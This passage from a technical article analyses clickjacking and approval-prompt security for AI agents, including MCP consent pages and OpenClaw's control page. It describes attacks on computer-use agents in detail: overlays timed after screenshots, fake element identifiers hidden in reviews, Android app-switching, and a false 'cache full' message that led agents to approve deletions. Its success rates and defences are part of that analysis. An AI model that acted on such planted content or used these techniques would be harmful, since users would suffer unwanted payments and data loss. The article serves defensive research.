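The "Genuine prompt" column looks worse than it is, because pressing "Allow" on a counterfeit prompt doesn't approve anything.

An extension's panel is a safer place to display a prompt than a web page because pages can't draw outside their own area. An extension that inserts its prompt into the page loses this protection, as happened with the password managers. Both browser rows also assume an attacker inside the browser. Another app can cover the whole browser window or make it transparent, as TapTrap did on Android.

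A terminal is the weakest place to show an approval prompt because it has no protected area. Any program that can write to the terminal can imitate the prompt or surround it with misleading text. If the agent's commands can also send keystrokes to the terminal, they can answer the prompt. A developer can prevent both attacks by running the commands without access to the terminal.

The table leaves out the sixth condition, that the description matches the action, because moving a prompt elsewhere doesn't make its wording accurate. For example, before version 2026.5.18, the approval display in the agent software OpenClaw could fail to show the whole action, according to VulDB, a database of software flaws.

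### Prompts that come in a series

Timing has the same mark in every row because the agent's request triggers the prompt wherever it appears. An attacker can influence the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file it reads, and so gain some control over when the person sees the prompt.

Agents also ask for approval often. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding task that sets off dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or outside request. If each new prompt puts "Allow" in the same place, a double-click on a harmless request could also approve the next one. In a terminal, pressing a key a moment too early could do the same, much like the "y" in Ruderman's 2004 example.

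Huang and colleagues used a game to get people clicking quickly at predictable moments. A long session with an agent may produce the same habit without anyone planning it. This differs from approval fatigue, in which people have time to read a prompt but no longer bother.

An activation delay would stop the accidental second click. In a session with 40 prompts, a half-second delay on each adds at most 20 seconds, and a one-second delay at most 40. Chrome's rule, which delays only people who are already clicking, would add less time. A terminal program can get a similar effect by discarding any keys pressed before the prompt appeared.

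Akhawe and colleagues' strongest defence requires a second click in an unpredictable place. That would be tiresome for someone answering 40 approval prompts in a row, so it makes more sense for the few actions a person can't undo, such as deleting a database or sending money.

### Connecting an agent to outside tools

People also approve connections between an agent and other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for these connections, in which the agent's software is the client and the program that offers the tools is the server. Before a client can use someone's calendar, for example, that person approves the connection on a web page. This consent page matters more than a typical agent approval prompt because one click can allow many later actions.

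Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets rules for the consent pages of proxy servers. A proxy server stands between clients and another company's service. It may use a single identity with that company for all its clients, which makes the following attack possible:

1. A person approves the proxy on the calendar company's site, and the site stores a cookie that records the approval.
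2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the person a link.
3. The person follows the link. The calendar site finds the cookie and skips its own consent page.
4. The proxy sends an access code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for access to the calendar.

The earlier click was genuine, but the person was approving a different client. This isn't UI redressing, because nobody has covered or moved a dialog. The remedy is an extra consent page on the proxy, where the person approves or refuses each client before the proxy contacts the calendar company. Attackers then have a reason to clickjack that page, so the rules have to require protection for it.

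Under the rules, the page must "clearly identify the requesting MCP client by name". It must show the scopes (the permissions the client wants) and the address that will receive the access token, and guard against forged requests. To stop clickjacking, it must also "prevent iframing" with either `frame-ancestors` or `X-Frame-Options: DENY`.

The proxy must also not set the cookie that tracks an approved request until the person has clicked to approve it. Otherwise, an attacker can send a crafted request that bypasses the approval page, even though the page still looks right.

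These rules are mandatory for proxy servers. More generally, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires MCP clients and servers to follow OAuth 2.1 security practices. OAuth 2.1 is the latest version of the protocol used by the approval pages that Huang and colleagues attacked.

The list of requirements for the consent page has no rule about timing, so a developer could follow every item and still have an "Allow" button that works the instant it appears. This gap matters because the double-click attack of 2012 and DoubleClickjacking both target OAuth pages that block framing.

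### What Cloudflare's guide adds

Cloudflare, which hosts websites and MCP servers, shows developers how to apply the rules in its guide *Securing MCP servers*. In what appears to be the older version of the guide, the developer's own code sends both `frame-ancestors 'none'` and `X-Frame-Options: DENY`. The sample also sets `default-src 'none'`, but it lists `frame-ancestors` separately because `default-src` doesn't cover it.

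In the other version of Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, the developer calls a library function that returns the headers and a single-use code for the form. The details of the request stay on the server, so a forged form can't switch the approval to a different client. This version is probably better because developers no longer have to remember the headers or spell them correctly, but they can still forget to send what the function returns.

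The library can't ensure that the page's text is true. Cloudflare warns that all the text describing the request can come from the client. Its sample page escapes that text, so the browser displays it instead of running it as code. But a malicious client can still register as "Green Street Books Assistant".

The address that will receive access is more useful than the name, because the attacker needs to control that address to benefit from the click. But this check fails when the client is an app on the person's own computer, because the address then points back to that computer. Cloudflare's sample can show only that access will go to an app there, not which one.

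Samples leave things out to stay short, but developers copy them, so two details of the guide's sample code deserve some caution. One sample page lists the scopes as checkboxes with every box already ticked, so a hurried or hijacked click grants all of them. The other, which sends people on to GitHub, doesn't list scopes at all, although the guide says the page must show them.

### OpenClaw's control page

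OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that people run on their own machines and can operate through a web page. The page is on port 18789 by default, according to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, so an attacker wouldn't have to search for it. Hiding a page like this in a frame is more dangerous than hiding a Like button, because the page controls a program that can run commands.

To block framing, OpenClaw changed its control page to send `X-Frame-Options: DENY` and `frame-ancestors 'none'`, and added an automated test that should catch the accidental removal of either header. At the time, the page kept its login token in the browser's local storage rather than in a cookie, so a `SameSite` setting couldn't have kept the login out of a frame. Whether a framed copy would have been logged in depended on how the browser separated the storage of different sites.

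The same change also blocked an attack that doesn't need a frame. The control page sends instructions to OpenClaw's server, the Gateway, over a live connection called a WebSocket. The Gateway now rejects control-page connections from another origin unless the owner has listed that origin. Without this check, a framing header would protect the buttons, but an attacker could still bypass them through the WebSocket.

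The framing change also dealt with links that point the control page at a different Gateway. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw from January 2026 in which the page trusted such a link and sent the person's login token to whatever address it named. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29. With the framing change, the page ignores a new address if it is inside a frame, and otherwise stores it as "pending". The word "pending" suggests that the person had to confirm the address. If so, an attacker could have used a hidden frame to trick them into confirming it.

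Snyk's *Improper Restriction of Rendered UI Layers or Frames Affecting openclaw package* (2026) lists a medium-severity framing flaw in versions before 2026.2.19. It's unclear whether this is the flaw the change fixed.

OpenClaw has since added separate approval pages, which people can open from a notification. OpenClaw's *Security model* says that the link to such a page "identifies the approval, never authorizes it". Anyone who obtains the link still has to log in before they can approve a command. The Gateway also reserves these addresses, so a plugin can't put a counterfeit prompt there. If the connection drops while a request is waiting, the control page keeps showing the request, but nobody can approve it there until the connection returns. The page doesn't resend old approvals.

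These protect well against counterfeit prompts and forged approvals, but they don't address timing. An approval page that opens from a notification may appear while someone is doing something else.

OpenClaw also has an embedded mode, in which a plugin such as MCP Relay hosts the control page inside another interface. The host's grant limits what the embedded page can do. But if the host uses a frame, OpenClaw has the same problem as Auth0's older login page, because a framing header can't stop a trusted host from covering parts of the page.

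OpenClaw can also send approval prompts for commands to Discord, a chat service, either privately or in a channel. Discord's app then draws the prompt, so OpenClaw's headers have no effect there. A person who uses Discord on a phone answers the prompt on a second device. But if Discord is open in a browser that the agent operates, the agent can still reach the prompt.

### A channel the agent can't touch

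Weng gives the most exact statement of what an agent approval prompt needs. The paper assumes the worst case, that an attacker fully controls the agent, including its summaries and anything it writes to the terminal. Consent then requires four things:

1. A trusted program describes the action from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go.
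3. The person sees the description and answers it over a channel that the agent can "neither draw to, overlay, nor auto-answer".
4. The approval covers only that exact action.

The third requirement corresponds to three of the conditions for consent. If the agent can't draw on the channel, it can't put a counterfeit prompt there, and if it can't overlay the channel, it can't hide the real prompt. If it also can't answer the prompt, the input came from somebody else.

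Weng's channel doesn't prevent attacks that use timing or the pointer. An agent that can't tamper with the channel can still choose when to make a request, and it could send a harmless request followed immediately by a harmful one. An agent that controls the mouse could also move the pointer onto "Allow" just before the person clicks, and the click would still come from the person. The channel therefore also needs an activation delay, and the agent shouldn't be able to move the pointer while a prompt is showing.

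Weng's prototype, about 500 lines long, doesn't include the channel. It analyses a command, describes it, and ties the approval to a fingerprint of that command. In three tests that swapped in a different action after approval, the prototype refused the new action each time. Weng calls this a demonstration that the mechanism works as intended, not an experimental finding. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't act without going through it. The paper's larger measurements test how well the program recognises dangerous commands, so they aren't evidence that anybody can protect the channel on an ordinary computer.

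Weng expects the channel to be weakest in a terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate device or connection ("out-of-band"). This agrees with the last two rows of the table of places, though Weng's ranking is also based on reasoning rather than testing.

### What wallets do differently

Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the key to someone's cryptocurrency, provide such a channel for a narrower job. In the design Weng describes, transaction details go directly from a protected chip to a trusted screen. Malicious software on the computer can send a payment request but can't change what the screen displays.

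A software-only wallet can use part of this idea. Suppose it opens Green Street Books in a frame, and the shop asks for $12. The wallet draws the approval outside the frame, using the payee and amount from the transaction it is about to sign. The browser confines the shop's page to its frame, so the shop can't cover the approval or change the amount.

Here the wallet is the outer page and the untrusted page is in the frame, which reverses the usual clickjacking arrangement. The outer page can cover the framed one, but not the other way round, so the trusted interface should be on the outside. The wallet still needs its own framing restriction, because otherwise an attacker could put the whole wallet in a frame.

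A wallet's approval prompt is easier to make understandable than an agent's. A payment consists mostly of a recipient and an amount, which a person can read after a little decoding, but an agent might ask to run a script whose effects depend on other files. If nobody can say in a sentence what the script will do, even a perfectly protected screen doesn't help much.

### Tool interfaces inside chat apps

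Chat apps also have to choose whether to draw approval prompts inside or outside the area a tool controls. Some MCP servers supply interface elements, such as a form or a chart, that the chat app displays in the conversation, and OpenClaw's documentation calls these MCP Apps. If the chat app puts each one in a frame and draws its own prompts outside the frame, the tool's interface can't cover a prompt or press its buttons.

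OpenClaw follows this approach on its public pages for shared conversations. It puts saved widgets (small interactive displays) in separate frames that can run scripts but have limited network access and no access to the Gateway. These pages have nothing to approve, so the example shows how to isolate a widget but not whether a live prompt beside one is safe.

Even with good isolation, the tool could probably still draw a counterfeit prompt inside its own frame, in the same style as the chat app. The counterfeit could ask for a password, or lead people to assume that prompts in the conversation are harmless.

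The tool might also be able to move a real prompt by resizing its own widget. When a saved conversation reloads, OpenClaw reserves each widget's last known height so that the messages around it stay still, but a widget can change size when its content changes. In a chat app that places approval prompts between messages, a widget that grew or shrank just before the user clicked could move "Allow" under the pointer. An app can avoid this by keeping the prompt in a fixed place outside the scrolling conversation, or by ignoring clicks for a short time after the prompt moves. Chrome disables its location button while the button is moving.

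### An old problem or a new one?

There is a good case that agents make these attacks more harmful but don't otherwise change them. A hijacked click that once posted a Like can now run a command. OpenClaw protected its control page with the same two headers that a bank would use, and Snyk filed the OpenClaw flaw under the same category as framing flaws in other software. MCP's consent page is an OAuth approval page with extra rules, and researchers were hijacking clicks on such pages by 2012. Weng's requirements also adapt older work, including a 2008 method for ensuring that people see the document they are signing.

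Weng argues that agent approval prompts differ from web dialogs in two ways. First, the program that describes the request may be the attacker. On the web, the payment service wrote an honest dialog and somebody else interfered with it, but a hijacked agent can write a misleading summary itself, and no header or delay would detect that. Second, the real action may be a low-level command that means little to the person even when the software displays it accurately.

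The first difference has a precedent on Android, where an app that asks for camera access may also be malicious and also chooses when to ask. Android handles this by drawing the permission prompt itself, in its own words. The software that runs an agent can do the same, and if it lets the agent write the summary instead, the developer can change that design.

The second difference, which is harder to dismiss, is that an agent can ask for almost anything, so nobody can write its prompts in advance the way Android does for its fixed list of permissions. Chrome's permission buttons have the same limit for payments.

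Hidden frames, covered text and badly timed clicks are mostly old problems with higher stakes when agents are involved, and developers can use the existing defences now. Making prompts describe actions accurately needs new work. Nearly every clickjacking defence also assumes that only the person uses the mouse and keyboard, which needs rethinking because some agents now use them too.

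## When the agent is the one clicking

A computer-use agent is an AI agent that operates ordinary software through its user interface. It takes a screenshot or reads a description of the page, chooses an action, and sends a click or keystrokes. It encounters the same confirmation dialogs that people do, and attackers can try the same tricks on it.

### What an agent's click can prove

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a book from Green Street Books for no more than $15. The agent reaches the $12 payment dialog and presses Pay. The person never sees the dialog, so the click can't show that they agreed to its contents. They gave their consent in the instruction, and the click shows at most that the agent judged the payment to fall within it.

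Most of the six conditions still matter, because they determine whether the agent had a fair chance to judge correctly, but some of them change meaning:

| Condition | What it means when an agent clicks |
|---|---|
| The prompt is genuine | Matters more, because the text of a counterfeit prompt can change what the agent does next |
| Display integrity | The screenshot or page description includes the whole dialog, unaltered |
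| Pointer integrity | The click reaches the element that the agent chose |
| Temporal integrity | The dialog hasn't changed since the agent looked |
| Input authenticity | Fails by design, because software makes every click |
| The description matches the action | Unchanged |

A false cursor probably has little effect on an agent that clicks by screen coordinates, since the agent doesn't use the cursor to aim. Timing is a much bigger problem for agents than for people.

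### The Operator case

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tested Operator, an early OpenAI computer-use agent that worked in a web browser. They built a mock blog page and lined up its "Enter the blog" button with a hidden payment form from another site, where the browser was already logged in. When they asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, it clicked the only button it could see, and the click submitted the simulated payment.

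Operator didn't ask the user to confirm the payment. In such agents, the model usually judges which actions are sensitive enough to need confirmation, and this action looked like opening a blog. An attacker who disguises a payment this way can therefore keep the agent from asking for confirmation.

Jones and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the delay between looking and clicking. But as they describe the page, the form was already lined up with the button, so this was ordinary clickjacking and would probably have fooled a person too. They report one scenario and no success rate, so the case shows only that the attack was possible in 2025. OpenAI has since added mitigations.

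### A viewer that takes seconds to act

An activation delay of half a second or a second gives people time to stop, but agents are much slower. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

If a dialog appears at time *A*, the click arrives at time *C*, and the activation delay is *d*, the software accepts the click when:

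*C* − *A* ≥ *d*

An agent that took its screenshot at time *S* needs a different guarantee:

*A* ≤ *S*

Suppose the agent takes its screenshot at 0 seconds, the dialog appears at 1 second, and the click arrives at 6.51 seconds. The dialog has then been visible for 5.51 seconds, so even if it ignored clicks for its first five seconds, it would accept this one, although it isn't in the agent's screenshot. A delay long enough for the slowest agent would make people wait more than 13 seconds.

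Xu tested several ways to exploit this gap. The attacker already had a program running on the same desktop, with an ordinary user's privileges, and changed the screen one second after the screenshot. Each method had 15 trials on each of three tasks:

| What appeared after the screenshot | Clicks the attacker received |
|---|---|
| A banner in the corner | 0 of 45 |
| A warning dialog in the centre | 0 of 45 |
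| A window covering the whole screen | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| A small window over the "Place Order" button | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| An invisible element over the web page | 45 of 45 (100%) |

The corner banner didn't block the click. The central dialog usually made the agent report that it couldn't continue, which stopped the task but didn't hijack it. The attacker had prepared the small window in advance and kept it hidden, so the agent's screenshot showed only the shop. The invisible element didn't change how the page looked, even at the moment of the click.

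The small window depended on the attacker knowing where the agent would click. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 57.8% of trials and against Qwen3.6-plus in none, because those models clicked lower than Claude did. Xu expects that an attacker could correct for this by moving the window. The invisible element covered the whole page, so where the agent clicked hardly mattered. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 91.1% of trials and against Qwen3.6-plus in all of them.

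The 100% figures show only that the methods work reliably on one test checkout page with a fixed delay. The attacker also starts with a lot of access, since a program that can raise windows over a shop can often press the shop's buttons itself. The study is more useful as a measurement of the gap, which other attackers can exploit with less access.

### Rechecking the screen before acting

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and cancels the click if any of three checks finds a change:

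1. The 160-by-160-pixel square around the click no longer looks the same.
2. More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed noticeably.
3. A new window has opened with a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

With Claude, this stopped all 180 trials of the visible methods and took less than a tenth of a second. The small window already existed when the agent took its first screenshot, so it got past the third check, but it changed the pixels around the click.

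The defence compares two screenshots, so it could not detect the invisible element. It cancelled one click in 45, and only because an unrelated animation was running.

It would probably also miss a small change to the text of a dialog. If the payment page changed "$12" to "$72" after the screenshot, all three checks would pass and the agent would pay well over its $15 limit. The amount is at least 110 pixels above the middle of the Pay button, and the square extends only 80 pixels in that direction. The changed digit, 10 pixels wide and 16 tall, covers less than 0.01% of a 1920-by-1080 screen, far below the 0.2% limit.

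A video or a rotating advertisement can exceed the same limit. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%, and busy web pages would probably trigger more. ClearClick also had false alarms, but they are less of a problem for an agent, which can take another screenshot and try again without bothering anyone, unless the page never stops changing.

### Clicking an element instead of a position

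A hostile website can exploit the gap without a program on the computer. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they had built and five real websites. Seven of the agents click a position on the screen, and the other three click an element, such as a button, that they pick from the page's structure.

| What changed after the agent looked | Agents that click positions | Agents that click elements |
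|---|---|---|
| A button moved or something covered it (5 cases) | All failed every case | None failed |
| A price, bid or stock level changed (7 cases) | All failed every case | All failed every case |
| A code or puzzle expired (2 cases) | All failed every case | All failed every case |

If an agent clicks a position, the click goes to whatever is there. If it targets an element instead, the click follows the element when it moves and usually fails when it disappears. Reading the page's structure isn't enough if the agent still clicks positions. Midscene, an agent that did this, failed every case.

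An agent can choose the right element and still make a mistake if the element's meaning changes before the click. In one test, the researchers told agents to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 and then changed to $700 before the click, so the agents pressed Buy at a price above the limit.

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence that records changes to the page's elements, text and layout while the agent is choosing its action. If anything relevant changes, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one agent, running each case ten times. Every case produced at least one failure without the defence, and none did with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference.

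A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. An attacker would have trouble timing an attack to fall within it, because an agent's planning time varies and the page can't observe it. Unnecessary interruptions are a larger problem, and the researchers expect them on pages where advertisements refresh.

This monitor would catch the change from "$12" to "$72" because the page's text changes, but it can't detect another program's window. Screenshots can reveal the window but may miss the changed amount. Xu recommends combining the two checks but leaves the page check as future work.

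Browsers are better placed to close the gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent attach a condition to a click, so that the browser performs it only if the button and the details around it haven't changed. Chromium already does some of this. Its code for agents tries points on the target until it finds one where a click would reach that element, and it checks that a form control is enabled before clicking it. These checks deal with covered and disabled buttons, but their code doesn't compare prices.

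### Text that imitates the page's structure

Attackers can also tamper with how an agent reads the page's structure. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn a page into a list of elements, each with a label and an identifier. The model picks an identifier from the list, and the agent's software clicks the matching element.

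The attacker posts a product review containing text formatted like an entry in the list. The fake entry describes a "Read More" button but gives the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. When somebody asks the agent to summarise the reviews, the model chooses "Read More" to see the rest, and the software clicks "Buy Now".

This is close to covering a real button with a false label, except that the attacker changes only what the model reads. The page on the screen is intact, so a screenshot comparison or a visibility check would not detect the attack. The page also doesn't change between the reading and the click, so the monitor that Jiang and colleagues built would not detect it either.

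The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, all of which numbered elements in a predictable order. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each element a random identifier that the attacker couldn't guess. Claude in Chrome did ask the user for approval before clicking, but its prompt didn't identify the element, so the user couldn't tell whether they were approving a click on "Read More" or "Buy Now".

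Page structure is worth using if the agent's software ties each click to an element and the page's author can't forge the identifiers. Covered and moving buttons are then less dangerous, but the agent still has to check that the price is the one it agreed to.

### Switching apps on Android

Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used the same delay against six Android agents. The average time from observation to action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. The attack needs a malicious app, but the app needs no dangerous permissions and draws no overlay:

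1. The user asks the agent to do something in the app, such as write a note.
2. The app shows an ordinary button, and the agent observes the screen.
3. While the model is choosing what to do, the malicious app opens a different app with a sensitive button in the same place.
4. The agent's tap lands on that button.

In the researchers' example, a tap meant to create a note buys something in a shopping app. Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents. The attacker has to know roughly how long the agent takes and where the target button is, but can measure both beforehand on a similar phone.

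Qian and colleagues say the attack needs no visual deception, which is right for a single tap. Both screens are genuine and fully visible, and the agent's decision makes sense for the screen it observed. A person holding the phone would see the new app open and could stop.

The claim is less convincing for attacks that have to get past a confirmation dialog. The dialog appears after the redirected tap, so the agent observes the screen again before answering. When a request to delete files came without explanation, the agents refused it in 59 of 60 trials. When the malicious app first displayed a message saying that the cache was full and that the user should delete cached files, the agents approved the deletion in 34 of 60 trials. Two agents approved it three times out of ten, and one approved it every time.

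Nothing covered the dialog in those trials, but the message misrepresented what the deletion was for. That is closer to persuasion than to UI redressing, and a person might fall for it too. The 59 refusals are encouraging because they show a second look can catch a misdirected tap, as long as the attacker hasn't supplied a reason to continue.

Two precautions helped the attacker. Forcing the agent to spend longer reasoning gave the attacker more time to switch apps. Restricting the agent to certain apps made it treat the unexpected app as an error and go straight back to the malicious one, which could then repeat the attack.

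### Defences designed for people

Framing restrictions protect agents and people equally because the browser enforces them before anyone clicks. If the hidden form in the Operator test was in a frame, a header from the payment site would have stopped the attack. Intersection Observer version 2 should also protect both, because it detects when a frame is transparent or covered. Neither defense helps when a website changes its own price or a malicious app opens another app.

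Activation delays offer almost no protection, because the agent is so slow that the delay expires before it clicks. Requiring pointer re-entry is probably no better, because an agent's pointer often jumps to the button just before the click, which could satisfy the requirement even if the agent hasn't seen the new dialog.

Android's obscured-touch filter doesn't stop the app-switching attack, because the sensitive app is in front and nothing covers it. The December 2025 fix for transparent windows doesn't apply either, since the window is opaque. The filter can still protect the customer on Android 16, where it often blocks accessibility services too. An agent that works through such a service may then be unable to press Pay, even when the customer wants it to.

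Akhawe and colleagues favoured a second confirmation in a new place. This defence may be more useful for agents than for people, because an agent has to take a new screenshot and so has a chance to notice that its previous click went somewhere unexpected. The Android refusals support this, although the false message about the cache shows how an attacker might get around the defence.

### Results on newer models

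*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a study in which early agents clicked malicious pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups didn't help. Later work gives less direct evidence of how newer models handle deceptive interfaces.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated attacks automatically and tested them on seven agent systems, using models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its twelve attack strategies, "UI Redressing / Visual Ambiguity", covers overlays, lookalike interfaces, misleading labels and outdated assumptions about where things are. This strategy was particularly effective at getting OpenClaw and two similar agents to save malicious instructions in files they would read again later, but much less effective at making agents act on instructions already there.

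This is evidence that misleading interfaces still influence fairly recent models, but we can infer little from it about hidden buttons. The researchers left image-based attacks for future work, and saving a bad instruction is a different failure from pressing the wrong button. Their pipeline also kept only attacks that had already succeeded against a test agent, so success rates on the benchmark overstate how often a typical attempt would work.

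Defences have improved as well. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) tested a defence called Veer on web pages with deceptive interfaces. Agents using it were deceived in 4.5% of the configurations on one benchmark and in 1 of 315 on another. In all 12 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, Veer also increased the share of tasks that agents completed without being deceived. These results are good, but the tests used fixed sets of pages and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

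Researchers are now designing overlays to deceive models. *MobileProbe* (2026), a system for testing phone agents, scores each overlay from 0 to 5 on whether an agent would mistake it for a genuine system dialog or app notification. Some of its techniques use false premises, much like the message about the full cache, instead of direct instructions. An agent fooled by a fake prompt may then press the real button.
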